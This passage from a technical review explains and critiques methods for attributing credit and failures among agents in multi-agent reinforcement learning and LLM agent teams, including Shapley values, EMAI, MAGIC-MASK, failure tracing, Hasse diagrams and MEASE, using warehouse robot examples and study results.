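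The order of events can also change from run to run. Suppose that in the morning one robot unlocks the fire door before another finishes charging, but in the afternoon it unlocks the door afterward. A manager who reads a summary of the morning run could think that the second robot waits for the door, when the two events are unrelated.

Taking clips from several runs can also mislead viewers. Boggess (2025), in *Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, warns that combining information from agents with partial views may give an incomplete picture or produce behaviours that don't exist, though this is not an experimental result. For example, a clip of one robot opening a door on Monday, followed by a clip of another driving through it on Tuesday, would suggest teamwork that may never have happened.

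Agents that learn independently treat one another as part of the environment. If the supplier updates one robot, the other seven may face different situations and get different results, even though their own networks haven't changed. Their old importance scores could then be out of date.

### The first robot to show a problem

The first agent to misbehave may not be the one that caused the failure, so choosing the moment it starts to misbehave as the key event can point to the wrong agent. Shefin, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Failure Analysis in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, measured how often this happens. They forced one agent in each run to take its worst actions, and used a detector that flags an agent when its policy becomes unusually sensitive to small changes in what it observes. In one task, three or five agents had to spread out and cover a set of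 landmarks, and in the other, three agents fought a StarCraft battle. The table shows how often the first agent flagged was not the one they had disturbed, for teams trained with two algorithms.

| Task | MADDPG | HATRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Landmarks, 3 agents | 4.3% | 0.9% |
| Landmarks, 5 agents | 11.9% | 1.1% |
| StarCraft, 3 agents | 16.0% | 5.2% |

In one five-agent run, the researchers disturbed agent 3 from step 5 to step 8. The detector flagged agent 1 at step 7, while agent 3's readings stayed fairly low, so a clip centred on the first alarm would have followed agent 1 instead of agent 3.

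Going from three agents to five almost tripled the error rate with MADDPG but hardly changed it with HATRPO, so the number of agents isn't the only factor. Shefin and colleagues attribute the difference to MADDPG's noisier training. These error rates are for one detector on runs with a single, deliberate fault, and a person watching the same runs might do better or worse.

### What people missed in a 16-minute game

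Penney, Dodge and colleagues (2017) studied how people search a recording in which many things happen at once in *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents*. Twenty students who had played StarCraft worked in pairs to assess what they were told was an AI player from a 16-minute game, though both players were human professionals. The pairs could move around the map, pause and rewind, and they wrote down every decision they thought was critical to the outcome. They took 34 minutes on average, about twice the length of the game.

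The players built eight new bases during the game, and each one gave its owner more resources. Eight of the ten pairs listed at least three of these as critical decisions, so they clearly thought bases mattered. Only one pair listed all eight. Five pairs missed the last base, which a player built when there were hundreds of objects and events to follow.

Penney and colleagues attributed nine of the missed bases to something else catching the pair's attention, which in eight cases was units that were fighting or looked as if they might. Fighting also distracted participants from scouting, in which a player sends units to find out what the opponent is doing. They said that good scouting was critical, and they noted examples early in the game. Once the fighting began, they rarely noted any, although the players continued to scout.

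A summary of the eight robots could fail for the same reason. If an overhead clip shows a near collision in one aisle and a robot pressing a switch in another, the manager will probably watch the near collision and may miss the switch press.

Rewinding helped some pairs, but it took time. The pair that rewound most spent 61 minutes on the game, and one of them still complained that they couldn't keep track of everything. Three other pairs hardly rewound and accepted that they would miss things.

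The study is direct evidence that people overlook events they consider important, but weaker evidence about the effect of adding agents. One player commanded each army, so the units didn't have independent policies, and the study didn't include a simpler game for comparison. Some pairs even missed a base 90 seconds into the game, when there were only 13 objects to watch.

Professional commentators face the same task live. *How the Experts Do It* (Dodge, Penney and colleagues, 2017) analysed ten professional StarCraft games, each with two commentators. They switched between displays about 11 times a game, but almost always kept a list on screen of what each side was building, so they could see actions in progress anywhere on the map. The study didn't measure what the commentators missed.

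The commentators could see the whole map, while each player saw only part of it. They often switched to a player's own view to check what that player knew. A manager watching eight robots from above would need to do the same. A robot that drives towards a blocked aisle looks careless to the manager, but it may not be able to see the blockage.

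## Which agent's action mattered, and when?

If either of two robots can hold a door open, removing them one at a time suggests that neither matters. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members, avoids this mistake by also measuring what each robot would add to a smaller team.

### Sharing out the team's reward

Let v(S) be the reward the team earns if only the agents in group S follow their trained policies while the rest do something simple, such as act at random. Imagine that the agents switch to their trained policies one after another. An agent's Shapley value is the average amount it adds when its turn comes, over all possible orders. For n agents, this is

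φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum covers every group S that doesn't include agent i. With two agents there are only two orders, so robot A's value is

φ_A = ½[v(A) − v(∅)] + ½[v(A, B) − v(B)].

Suppose agent A earns 6 points alone, agent B earns 2 alone, and the two together earn 12. A adds 6 points if it joins the team first and 10 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is the average of the two, 8. B adds 2 or 6, so its value is 4. The two values add up to the team's 12 points.

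The next table applies the formula to three pairs of robots that each earn 10 points together and nothing when both act at random.

| How the robots work | A alone | B alone | Loss if one acts at random | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate jobs | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Either can hold the door | 10 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Both must hold the door | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

The backups now get credit, but all three pairs get the same credit. A viewer who sees only the Shapley values can't tell whether the team could manage without one of the robots. This can be worked out from the four rewards used to calculate the values, because v(A, B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(∅) is 0 for separate jobs, −10 for backups and +10 when both robots are necessary.

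The number of groups doubles with each extra agent. Eight robots form 256 groups, and the 27 agents in the largest StarCraft battle form about 134 million. If chance affects the result, each group also needs several simulated runs. Sampling orders at random reduces the work but gives only an estimate. With 27 agents, 100 random orders involve at most about 2,600 groups.

The values also depend on what the inactive agents do. A robot that acts at random may block an aisle, so the same robot could look more useful when compared with acting at random than with staying parked.

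### Finding the moment as well as the agent

A Shapley value for a whole run measures how much an agent contributed, but not when. To get a value for one moment, we can start every simulation from the same saved state instead of from the beginning.

Suppose robot A is about to press the switch that unlocks the fire door. Robot B will earn 100 points if it can take the shortcut through that door and 80 if it has to go the long way round. If B acts at random, no robot delivers the parcel.

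| Moment | Both follow their policies | Only B does | Only A does | Neither does | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the press | 100 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 90 |
| Just after the press | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The press saves 20 points, and A gets half the credit because its action helps only if B makes the delivery. A's value then falls to zero, which marks the press as a key event even though the reward comes 640 steps later. But scoring a 1,000-step run of eight robots this way would require estimating 256,000 team rewards.

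*MACIE* (Weinberg, 2025) combines Shapley values with a learned model that predicts how the other agents would respond. In one of its four small test tasks, two predators chase prey. The first predator's score was −8.3 and the second's was 3.3, which would mean that the first did more harm than random actions would have.

These results are weak evidence that the method works. The agents followed simple hand-set policies instead of trained ones, and no task had more than three agents. For a grid task, the paper reports 4.87 and 5.33 both as Shapley values and as the losses from replacing one agent, but elsewhere it gives those losses as 4.20 and 5.80. The method also sampled 12 to 15 groups per task to save time, although teams of two or three agents have only four or eight possible groups.

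A more serious problem is that MACIE's formula for how two agents interact can give the wrong label. It subtracts both agents' individual effects from their combined effect and labels a positive result as cooperation and a negative one as interference or redundancy. If the individual effects are the losses from replacing one agent at a time, two robots that can each hold the door alone score +10 and are labelled as cooperating, while two that must hold it together score −10 and are labelled as interfering or redundant.

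### Learning which agents can act at random

*Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) extends mask networks to teams, which avoids testing every group of agents. The method, EMAI, gives each agent its own mask network and trains all the networks together. The goal is the same as StateMask's, except that the networks must preserve the whole team's reward. At each step, the most important agent is the one whose mask network is least likely to randomize its action.

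Training the mask networks together matters because random actions by two agents can do harm that neither would do alone. A central network combines the mask networks' values into one estimate for the whole team, much as QMIX does. Like StateMask, EMAI doesn't need the original agents' Q-values.

Chen and colleagues compared EMAI with three other ways of ranking agents. The first was StateMask, trained separately for each agent, treating the other agents as part of the environment. The second used the values that methods such as QMIX learn for each agent, and the third used gradients of the agents' action probabilities. They tested the methods on seven tasks, including StarCraft battles, football and moving to landmarks.

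In the fidelity test, a method's score is the change in the team's reward from randomizing the action of the agent it ranks highest at each step, divided by the change from randomizing the action of an agent chosen at random. If the team normally earns 20 points, but earns 16 when the agent is chosen at random and 10 when the method chooses it, the method scores (20 − 10)/(20 − 16) = 2.5. A score below 1 is worse than random choice.

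EMAI had the highest score in all seven tasks, beating the other methods by 11% to 118%. In the battle with 27 agents, the other methods scored close to 1 or lower, so their rankings were about as useful as picking agents at random.

This test checks which agent EMAI picks at each step, but not whether it picks the right steps. The test randomizes one agent's action at every step, including steps where no agent's action matters. Making a short summary also requires comparing scores between steps, which the test does not evaluate.

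Chen and colleagues also put the rankings to practical use in two experiments. In one, they added noise to what the highest-ranked agent observed. In the other, they tried to improve the team by replacing that agent's action with one it had taken in a similar situation during a high-scoring run. The table shows the average change in reward over 500 runs, with the best of the three other methods for comparison.

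| Task | Noise: EMAI | Noise: best other method | Replacement: EMAI | Replacement: best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, mixed units | −0.68 | −0.25 | +0.75 | +0.37 |
| StarCraft, 27 against 30 | −1.41 | −0.48 | +1.11 | +0.90 |
| StarCraft, 8 against 8 | −1.43 | −0.53 | +0.92 | +0.71 |
| Football, counter-attack | −4.45 | −3.45 | +1.44 | +0.07 |
| Football, three against one and a keeper | −2.30 | −1.89 | +0.33 | +0.03 |
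| Covering landmarks | −23.57 | −18.14 | +12.57 | +10.56 |
| Landmarks with communication | −7.18 | −6.24 | +0.72 | +0.24 |

EMAI did best in every row, though its lead was small compared with the variation in some tasks. Neither experiment included randomly chosen agents, so the table doesn't show how much of each change came from knowing which agent to target.

The rankings can also direct a viewer's attention. In one StarCraft win, EMAI marked the units at the edges of the army, which spread out to half-surround a larger enemy force. A viewer watching the fighting in the middle could easily overlook them. In a football attack, it marked the player carrying the ball, then the one who ran to receive the pass, and then the scorer. Of 36 people who watched recordings with agents marked by the different methods, 75% said EMAI's choices best matched their intuition, and 58% found them helpful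 for spotting flaws in the team's strategy. The survey didn't test whether viewers could predict what the team would do.

### Does MAGIC-MASK find jointly critical states?

Maliha and Hougen say that MAGIC-MASK identifies states that are critical for several agents together. Each agent has its own mask network, and the agents regularly share lists of states, so they spend less time testing random actions in states that others have already covered. Unlike EMAI, which explains a finished policy, MAGIC-MASK trains the agents' policies and masks at the same time.

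Three details of the method make the claim doubtful:

- **Separate environments.** In the printed algorithm, each agent acts in its own copy of the environment. If robot A acts at random in one copy, it can't affect robot B in another, so the test can't reveal that they depend on each other. The description of the highway task does mention a shared road, and some of the other games need several players, so this may not apply to every experiment.
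- **The training objective.** The printed mask loss is the squared difference between the average mask value and a threshold of 0.5. A network could satisfy it perfectly by giving every state a value of 0.5, whether or not the state matters. The algorithm adds a term for preserving reward, and an appendix adds reward and fidelity terms, but the paper doesn't give formulas for the added preservation and fidelity terms.
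- **The shared states.** An agent follows its policy if the mask value is above the threshold and acts at random otherwise. According to the main text, agents share the states in which they acted at random, which should be the unimportant ones, yet the algorithm calls them critical. An appendix says instead that agents share states with values above the threshold. That version fits the usual meaning of a critical state.

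MAGIC-MASK performed best in the reported results. Maliha and Hougen randomized actions at the steps that each method identified as critical, and randomizing the steps MAGIC-MASK identified caused the largest loss in all four games for which they give full results.

| Game | MAGIC-MASK | StateMask | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect 4 | 16.2% | 11.6% | 14.9% |
| Pong | 15.1% | 12.4% | 13.1% |
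| Doudizhu, a card game | 15.7% | 11.9% | 14.7% |
| Highway driving | 15.0% | 12.1% | 13.2% |

In a football task, randomizing MAGIC-MASK's critical steps lowered the reward by 3.25, compared with 2.00 for a baseline. Maliha and Hougen cite the EMAI paper for this baseline, but elsewhere they describe the baseline as a Shapley method, which EMAI is not.

The reported figures also have problems. The paper says that a larger loss is better, but reports that MAGIC-MASK had the smallest loss in every task. Its average reward in Pong is 22.5, although a player can win a standard game by at most 21 points. Each of the four comparison methods has exactly the same value in all four games on a measure of how much the policy shifts. Even if the rewards are right, a large loss from one agent's random actions shows only that the agent's own choices matter. Testing for jointly critical states would require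 randomizing several agents' actions in the same environment and comparing the loss with the losses from randomizing each agent alone.

### Tracing a failure back through the team

Knowing which agents matter for the reward doesn't show how one agent's mistake spreads to the others. Shefin and colleagues add a second stage to the alarm system that sometimes flagged the wrong agent first. It starts with the flagged agent and looks for another agent that could have caused the trouble:

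1. It takes a critic, a network that estimates an agent's future reward from the state and everyone's actions.
2. It calculates how strongly a small change in each teammate's action would affect the flagged agent's estimate, and whether the effect would grow faster as the change got larger.
3. It looks at the steps just before the alarm and adds up how unusual each teammate's behaviour was, counting only those steps where its influence was of this accelerating kind.
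4. It moves to the teammate with the highest total and repeats the search from there, until it finds no further source or returns to an agent it has already visited.

In the five-agent run where the first alarm pointed to agent 1, this search correctly identified agent 3. The method also draws a graph of how the trouble spread, whose arrows show the strength and timing of one agent's influence on another. A viewer could use the graph to choose clips of the original mistake and its later effects.

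| Task | Training algorithm | First alarm correct | Wrong alarms corrected | Correct after tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks, 3 agents | MADDPG | 95.7% | 66.9% | 98.6% |
| Landmarks, 3 agents | HATRPO | 99.1% | 66.7% | 99.4% |
| Landmarks, 5 agents | MADDPG | 88.1% | 40.1% | 92.8% |
| Landmarks, 5 agents | HATRPO | 98.9% | 48.6% | 99.2% |
| StarCraft, 3 agents | MADDPG | 84.0% | 70.8% | 88.2% |
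| StarCraft, 3 agents | HATRPO | 94.8% | 67.7% | 98.3% |

Tracing helped in every case, but the StarCraft result for MADDPG is puzzling. Correcting 70.8% of the wrong alarms should have raised accuracy from 84.0% to about 95%. Either tracing also replaced some correct answers with wrong ones, or one of the figures is a mistake.

Shefin and colleagues then checked whether the calculated influence matched real effects. They made the same harmful change to an agent's action at a moment of high, accelerating influence and at a moment of low influence. In the landmark tasks, the other agent stayed unstable for longer after the high-influence change in 71% to 82% of comparisons. In StarCraft, the figures were only 55% and 60%, where chance would give 50%. The high-influence change led to a greater loss of reward in 48% to 62% of comparisons across all tasks. The influence scores are therefore better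 at predicting how long the instability will last than how much reward the team will lose.

The method assumes that every failure starts with one agent, and the experiments created failures to fit this assumption. It also needs a critic that takes every agent's actions into account. MADDPG already trains one, but the researchers had to train an extra network for HATRPO afterwards. A warehouse manager without access to the simulator or the agents' networks couldn't use the method.

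### Failures in teams of language models

Teams of agents built on large language models raise the same question. One agent may plan a task while others search the web, write code and check the answer. If the answer is wrong, a developer wants to know which agent made the decisive mistake and at which step. The usual definition is the earliest action that, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success.

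Researchers introduced the benchmark Who&When in 2025 to test whether language models can find this step by reading a transcript. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several newer models on it. The short transcripts average 9 steps and the long ones 29.

| Model | Right agent, short | Right step, short | Right agent, long | Right step, long |
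|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62% | 51% | 57% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
| Sonnet 5 | 57% | 43% | 68% | 29% |
| Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |

Naming the agent is much easier than finding the step, particularly in long transcripts, where an agent may act many times. The differences between models are less certain, because the percentages for long transcripts all correspond to whole numbers out of 28, which means one transcript changes a score by almost 4 points.

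A model can have useful information even when it answers incorrectly. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of smaller, openly available models. With Qwen 7B, the classifier found the right step in 48% of short transcripts, compared with 14% for the best method of asking the model directly.

*ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also trains a network on a language model's internal activations. After training on separate data, it found the right step in 45% of Who&When's short transcripts and 33% of the long ones. The best of the other methods tested found it in 40% and 24%.

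Accuracy is much higher on *Who&When Pro* (2026), a benchmark of 12,326 failures. To create each one, the researchers replayed the beginning of a successful run exactly and then inserted a single error, so they knew where the failure began. In tests by Jin and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna found the right step 33% of the time when it read the whole transcript at once and 64% when it judged one step at a time. ReCast reached 91% after training on other examples from the same benchmark. Its accuracy on natural failures could be lower, because inserted errors may share patterns that a network can learn. The right step is also easier to guess in this benchmark, since picking one at random was right 26% of the time, compared with 6% for the long Who&When transcripts.

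You can't tell from reading a transcript whether changing a step would have changed the result. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that anyone who blames something in an agent's history should restore the run to that point, change only that part of the history and let the agent continue. Some methods already rerun agents this way, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no report of how accurately any of them restored the original state.

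In their own experiment, the researchers saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then restored each state and continued with a fixed policy. The continuation differed from the original in 9 states when the tool failure rate was 5%, and in 20 states when it was 20%. The saved states had left out the current position in the computer's sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers restored this position too, every continuation matched. The final scores had matched even before the fix, so checking only the scores would have missed the problem. Tests that return a simulated robot to a saved state could go wrong in the same way.

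### Which methods notice backups?

Only a method that changes several agents' behaviour in the same run can detect that they back each other up. The table shows what to expect when two robots are holding a door that one could hold alone.

| Method | What it changes | Likely result at the door |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | Every group of agents, or a sample | Both robots get equal credit |
| EMAI | Any combination of agents, chosen during training | At least one robot is important, but which one may be arbitrary |
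| MAGIC-MASK, as its algorithm is printed | Each agent in a separate environment | The dependence stays hidden |
| Shefin and colleagues' tracing | One agent's action at a time, slightly | Neither robot appears to have any influence |

EMAI's result is harder to predict than the table suggests. The best solution is to randomize one robot's actions and leave the other's unchanged. But randomizing robot A is harmless only while B holds the door, and a QMIX-type central network can't represent this dependence exactly. Training might therefore end with neither robot randomized, which would make both look important. Chen and colleagues didn't test such a case, and their fidelity test couldn't settle it because it randomizes only one agent per step.

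Backups also complicate the definition of a decisive mistake in language-model teams. Suppose one agent writes a wrong figure in a report and two reviewers miss it. Correcting any of the three steps would have made the report correct, but only the writer's step counts as decisive because it came first. If the report instead contains two separate errors, each enough to make it wrong, correcting either one alone wouldn't fix it, so no step counts as decisive. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) addresses this kind of ambiguity with a benchmark in which experts label failures from several perspectives, so more than one answer can be reasonable.

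## How can scattered events be combined into an account of a team's strategy?

A scoring method can pick out both the switch press and the later delivery through the fire door without showing the manager that the first made the second possible. An account of the team's strategy has to connect such events while staying short enough to read. Most attempts at this use charts, diagrams or sentences instead of video.

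### A chart of the likeliest plan

In their 2022 paper, Boggess and colleagues summarize a team's behaviour as a chart of completed tasks. They build it in four steps:

1. A user lists yes-or-no features that matter, such as whether a robot has detected a victim or finished rescuing one.
2. The researchers run the trained team and describe each moment by the features of all the agents together. Each combination becomes a point in a graph. Each observed move between combinations becomes an arrow, with a probability based on how often the team made it.
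3. Dijkstra's algorithm finds the likeliest path from the start to a state in which the team has reached its goal.
4. The chart keeps only the points on this path where an agent completes a task. If two agents complete a task together, it appears in both of their rows.

In the example with three search-and-rescue robots, the likeliest path has only 8 of the graph's 63 states, and the chart has three columns:

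| Agent | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | rescue victim | – | fight fire |
| Ground robot 1 | – | remove obstacle | – |
| Ground robot 2 | rescue victim | remove obstacle | – |

The method also works for larger teams. For 19 warehouse robots, the graph had 114 states and the chart had two columns. Every chart took less than a second to produce.

However, the most likely path may not show what the team usually does. Suppose the robots deliver parcel A before parcel B in 70% of runs, but by seven different paths through the graph, each with a probability of 10%. In the other 30% they deliver B first, always by the same path. The chart then shows B first, because that path is the most likely. One order of tasks can correspond to many paths because the graph also records what each robot has detected. Adding up the probabilities of all paths with the same order would solve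 the problem.

Boggess and colleagues call their summaries sound because the team made every transition in the graph. But the path can join transitions from different runs. If the features leave out battery charge, the chart might join the first half of a run with full batteries to the second half of a run with nearly empty ones. The path must also end at a goal, so the chart never shows how the team fails.

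In a study with 116 people, participants correctly answered an average of 1.8 of 2 questions with charts and 0.9 with animations of the same path. One question asked which robots are required to remove an obstacle. The chart clearly shows which robots removed it, but this can mislead people about which ones are required. In the example above, any of the three robots can fight the fire, but the chart lists only the drone. Participants rated the charts significantly higher than the animations on completeness, but not on the other six qualities, such as how well they helped people understand the mission.

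### Asking when, why not and what

A manager can't tell from a chart why two robots ignored a blocked aisle, so the 2022 method uses the same graph to answer three types of question: when agents do something, why they don't do it in a particular state, and what they do under certain conditions.

For a "when" question, the method separates the states in which the agents may take the action from those in which they don't. The Quine–McCluskey algorithm, a standard way of simplifying logical formulas, then finds a short condition that distinguishes the two groups, and a template turns that condition into a sentence. For a "why not" question, the method compares the state the user asked about with the states in which the agents do take the action. For a "what" question, it reports the most frequent relevant action.

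A simple version of this method produced poor answers. Its explanation of when the drone rescues the victim included whether a ground robot had detected the fire, which is irrelevant, and omitted that a ground robot has to help. Boggess and colleagues added filters that use knowledge of the task to specify which agents, features and joint actions matter for each question. With four search-and-rescue robots, the unfiltered method hadn't answered the "when" question after an hour, while the filtered one took 0.03 seconds. The same 116 participants answered 5.2 of 6 questions correctly with filtered explanations and 2.3 with unfiltered ones.

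Part of this improvement comes from the expert who writes the filters. If the expert specifies that a rescue needs a drone and a ground robot, the explanation partly repeats what the expert already knew. Such an explanation would be less helpful for teamwork that the robots had learned on their own.

Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2023), in *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries*, extended the questions to sequences of tasks. A user might ask why the robots don't remove the obstacle before they fight the fire. The method writes the requested order as

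P>0 [F(τ₁ ∧ F(τ₂ ∧ …))],

where τ₁ and τ₂ are tasks completed by particular agents, F again means "at some point", and P>0 means "with a probability above zero". A program called a model checker then searches the whole graph for a path that fits.

If the method finds no match for the requested plan in the graph, the team may still be capable of it, because the graph contains only behaviour from recorded runs. The method therefore simulates more runs from the states that match the longest part of the plan, choosing those with the fewest samples. If these runs don't produce the plan either, the method explains why the first failing task can't happen as requested, corrects that part of the plan, and checks it again. It repeats these steps until it has explained every failure.

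For example, a user asks for a plan in which robots 1 and 2 remove the obstacle, then robot 1 rescues the victim alone. The method identifies two reasons why this fails: the team must fight the fire before removing the obstacle, and robot 1 needs robot 3's help with the rescue. In a study with 88 people, participants used such explanations to judge whether a new plan would work. On average, they answered 3.1 of 4 questions correctly with this method and 0.6 with a method adapted from single agents. The adapted method explained only the first failure, and some questions were impossible to answer without knowing the second.

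This approach could connect the switch with the fire door. If a user defines pressing the switch and delivering through the door as tasks, each state records whether the team has completed them, however long ago. The manager could then ask why no robot delivers through the door before another presses the switch, and learn that the press must come first.

"Must" is too strong, though, because the graph doesn't show whether a step is physically required or just a habit. If a third robot happened to finish charging before every delivery through the door, the method could also report charging as a requirement. Rerunning the trip without the charge would show whether it is needed.

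The extra simulations can also miss rare behaviour. Boggess and colleagues used 10 simulations of up to 50 steps in their experiments. If the team follows the requested plan in 1 of 200 attempts from the chosen states, 10 simulations have about a 5% chance of including it, so the method would probably report that the team can't follow a plan it occasionally does follow.

### Ordering only what has a fixed order

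The charts put all of a team's tasks in one sequence, which may be arbitrary if the robots act independently and share no clock. For such teams, Boggess and colleagues proposed in their 2026 paper a Hasse diagram, which draws an arrow between two tasks only if one has to come before the other. They build it from a single run:

1. List each agent's completed tasks in order.
2. Draw one point for each task and label it with every agent that took part.
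3. Draw an arrow from each task on an agent's list to the next one.
4. Remove any arrow that a longer path makes unnecessary.

Suppose robots A and B open a heavy door together. B then fetches a pallet, and the two robots lift it together. Meanwhile, robot C charges and then scans some shelves. The diagram has two branches:

- start → open door (A and B) → fetch pallet (B) → lift pallet (A and B)
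- start → charge (C) → scan shelves (C)

A's list goes straight from opening the door to lifting the pallet, but the path through B's task already implies that order, so step 4 removes the direct arrow. No arrow connects the two branches, so C might charge before, during or after the work with the pallet. The diagram covers all 10 orders in which the five tasks could happen.

Boggess and colleagues prove that every path in the diagram follows the order of each agent's tasks, and that each agent's full task list appears on some path. But an arrow shows only the order in one run. For example, C might have scanned the shelves first if its battery had been fuller.

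One task can also depend on another without an arrow between them. Pressing the switch and using the fire door are separate tasks done by different robots. If no shared task links them, the diagram puts them on separate branches, as if their order didn't matter. In the experiment with 4 warehouse robots and 19 tasks, the diagrams had 19 arrows, the same number as four separate lists joined only at the start would have.

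The method's answers allow for this uncertainty by separating tasks that must come first from tasks that may need to come first because their order is unknown. If the manager asks when A and B lift the pallet, the answer is that the door must be open and B must have fetched the pallet, and that C may need to charge. This caution can make the list of possible conditions too long to be useful. For the warehouse with 19 tasks, the answer to a "when" question contained no certain conditions and 153 uncertain ones.

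A second difficulty is choosing which run to show. Boggess and colleagues suggest simulating many runs and reporting a representative diagram, such as the most frequent one. But 100 runs with nine search-and-rescue robots produced 100 different diagrams, so none was the most frequent. Boggess and colleagues point out that the diagrams fell into only six types by number of arrows, but two diagrams with eight arrows each can describe completely different plans.

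The diagrams are compact, with an average of 8 points for the nine robots, compared with 534 for a set of graphs that showed each robot separately. This comparison overstates their advantage, because each diagram covers a single run while the graphs cover all 100. Users can leave out agents or tasks that don't interest them.

In the first of two studies, 20 people saw the information from the diagrams as a table of who did what and a list of ordering rules. The display showed the three most frequent plans and how often each occurred. Participants answered 4.25 of 6 questions correctly on average, compared with 3.1 when they saw a separate graph for each robot. They rated the new summaries significantly higher only for completeness.

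In the second study, 21 people answered questions using explanations that separated certain from possible conditions, or explanations that listed only supposedly certain ones. They did significantly better on all three types of question with the explanations that separated the two, without taking longer, and rated those explanations higher on all seven qualities. Some questions mainly tested reading. For example, one asked participants to select every task that could follow another, and the explanation listed those tasks.

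### Condensing actions instead of tasks

Someone has to define the tasks before any of these methods can work. Wai, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *MEASE*, start from the agents' basic actions instead, such as moving north or attacking a particular enemy. Their method needs only recordings of each agent's actions and the result of each run:

1. **Store the runs.** A neural network that serves as an episodic memory records which agent did what and when. It stores a new pattern if nothing already in memory is similar enough. To preserve the order of events, it gives the latest one a strength of 1 and weakens the earlier ones. If they lose 10% each time, three events have strengths of 0.81, 0.9 and 1.
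2. **Average over time.** The method divides a run into intervals and averages each agent's actions within each one, so that the dominant action stands out.
3. **Keep shared actions.** It removes any action that fewer than M agents take in an interval. M can be anything from 1 to the size of the team, and the experiments used 2.
4. **Merge repeats.** If the same pattern fills several intervals in a row, they become one line.

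From 1,000 runs of a battle between two groups of four tanks, the memory formed 8,012 patterns for events and 48 for whole runs. Its settings required events to match exactly but allowed runs within a pattern to differ considerably.

This winning run of a similar battle illustrates the last two steps. It comes from *Towards Explaining Sequences of Actions in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (Wai, Geng and colleagues, 2023), which describes a forerunner of the method. The second column gives each tank's main action, and the numbers after "attack" identify the enemies.

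| Steps | Tanks 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Actions shared by at least two |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | west, west, west, west | west |
| 4–6 | south, north, north, south | south, north |
| 7–9 | west, west, west, west | west |
| 10–12 | east, east, east, east | east |
| 13–15 | all attack 0 | attack 0 |
| 16–18 | all attack 3 | attack 3 |
| 19–21 | attack 1, attack 3, attack 1, attack 1 | attack 1 |
| 22–24 | attack 1, attack 1, attack 2, attack 1 | attack 1 |
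| 25–27 | all attack 2 | attack 2 |
| 28–30 | attack 2, attack 2, attack 2, east | attack 2 |

Merging the repeats leaves eight lines. The tanks move away from the enemy, spread out, move away again, advance, and then attack one enemy at a time. A viewer could easily miss this pattern in a video of four tanks firing at once.

The summary also leaves out a lot. During steps 22 to 24, tank 3 attacks enemy 2 before the others, but the shared-action rule removes this. The line "south, north" no longer shows which tanks went which way. The method produces only the actions, so a person has to look at the map to work out that "west" means "away from the enemy".

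*Explaining Sequences of Actions in Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (Wai, Geng and colleagues, 2024) applies the approach to a longer mission in which four tanks fight their way through eight points on a map. It divides 254 steps into 60 intervals and summarizes them in 26 lines. From step 77 on, every line pairs a direction with "no operation", the only action open to a destroyed unit. With four tanks and M set to 2, two tanks must have been destroyed while the other two moved together. If the team had lost one more, the last tank's route to the target would have disappeared from the summary.

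### Which events get left out?

The methods define events differently, so each leaves out different things. The table applies them to four events among the eight warehouse robots, assuming that only deliveries and other rewarded jobs are defined as tasks.

| What happens | Task chart | Hasse diagram | MEASE, with M = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One robot presses a switch | missing | missing | missing |
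| Two robots swerve to avoid a collision | missing | missing | probably averaged away |
| One robot gets lost for 200 steps | missing | missing | missing |
| Two robots lift a pallet together | shown | shown | shown only if both take the same action for long enough |

A user of the task-based methods could define more tasks by adding "switch pressed" or "near collision" to the list of features, but someone has to think of these features first. Each extra yes-or-no feature also multiplies the number of possible joint states for eight robots by 2⁸ = 256, although trained teams reach few of them.

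MEASE can find patterns that nobody thought to define, but it leaves out the switch press for two reasons. First, if it divides a 1,000-step run into 10 intervals, the press takes up only 1 of 100 steps, so the robot's main action in that interval is probably "forward". Second, even if the press lasted long enough to be the main action, only one robot would be doing it, which is below the threshold M. Setting M to 1 would keep such actions, but it would also keep everything else the eight robots did, making the summary much longer. A better rule might keep a lone action if a method such as EMAI had rated that agent as important at that moment.

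The shared-action rule suits teams that win by doing the same thing together, such as concentrating their fire, but not teams that divide the work. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) describes a kitchen in *Overcooked*, a cooking game for two agents, where the agent on the left has to pass onions and dishes over a counter to the agent on the right, who cooks. With M set to 2, MEASE would remove every action that the two agents didn't both take in the same interval, so its account would leave out most of their teamwork.

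Wai and colleagues say they used M = 2, but their published strategy for three agents balancing a ball on a platform lists two or three directions in most intervals. If each agent has one main action, two different directions can't both have the support of two of the three agents. The strategy must therefore come from another setting of M or from an earlier stage of the method.

None of the methods fully explains why the team acts as it does. MEASE leaves out the situation in which the agents act, so its summary can't show whether the tanks spread out because enemies were near or because it was step 4. Wai and colleagues name this as the next thing to add, as they did in 2023. The answers to "when" questions include conditions, but only those a user listed in advance.

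### Does the team still win if it follows the explanation?

Wai and colleagues suggested in their 2023 paper that another team might be able to play about as well as the original by using the extracted strategies. They later tested this in the tank battle by having the tanks follow the summary as a script instead of the trained policy, in ten sets of 1,000 runs. They also changed the opening moves in three ways to see which parts mattered.

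| What the tanks followed | Wins | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| The original policy | 93.7% | 19.53 |
| The extracted script | 93.2% | 19.59 |
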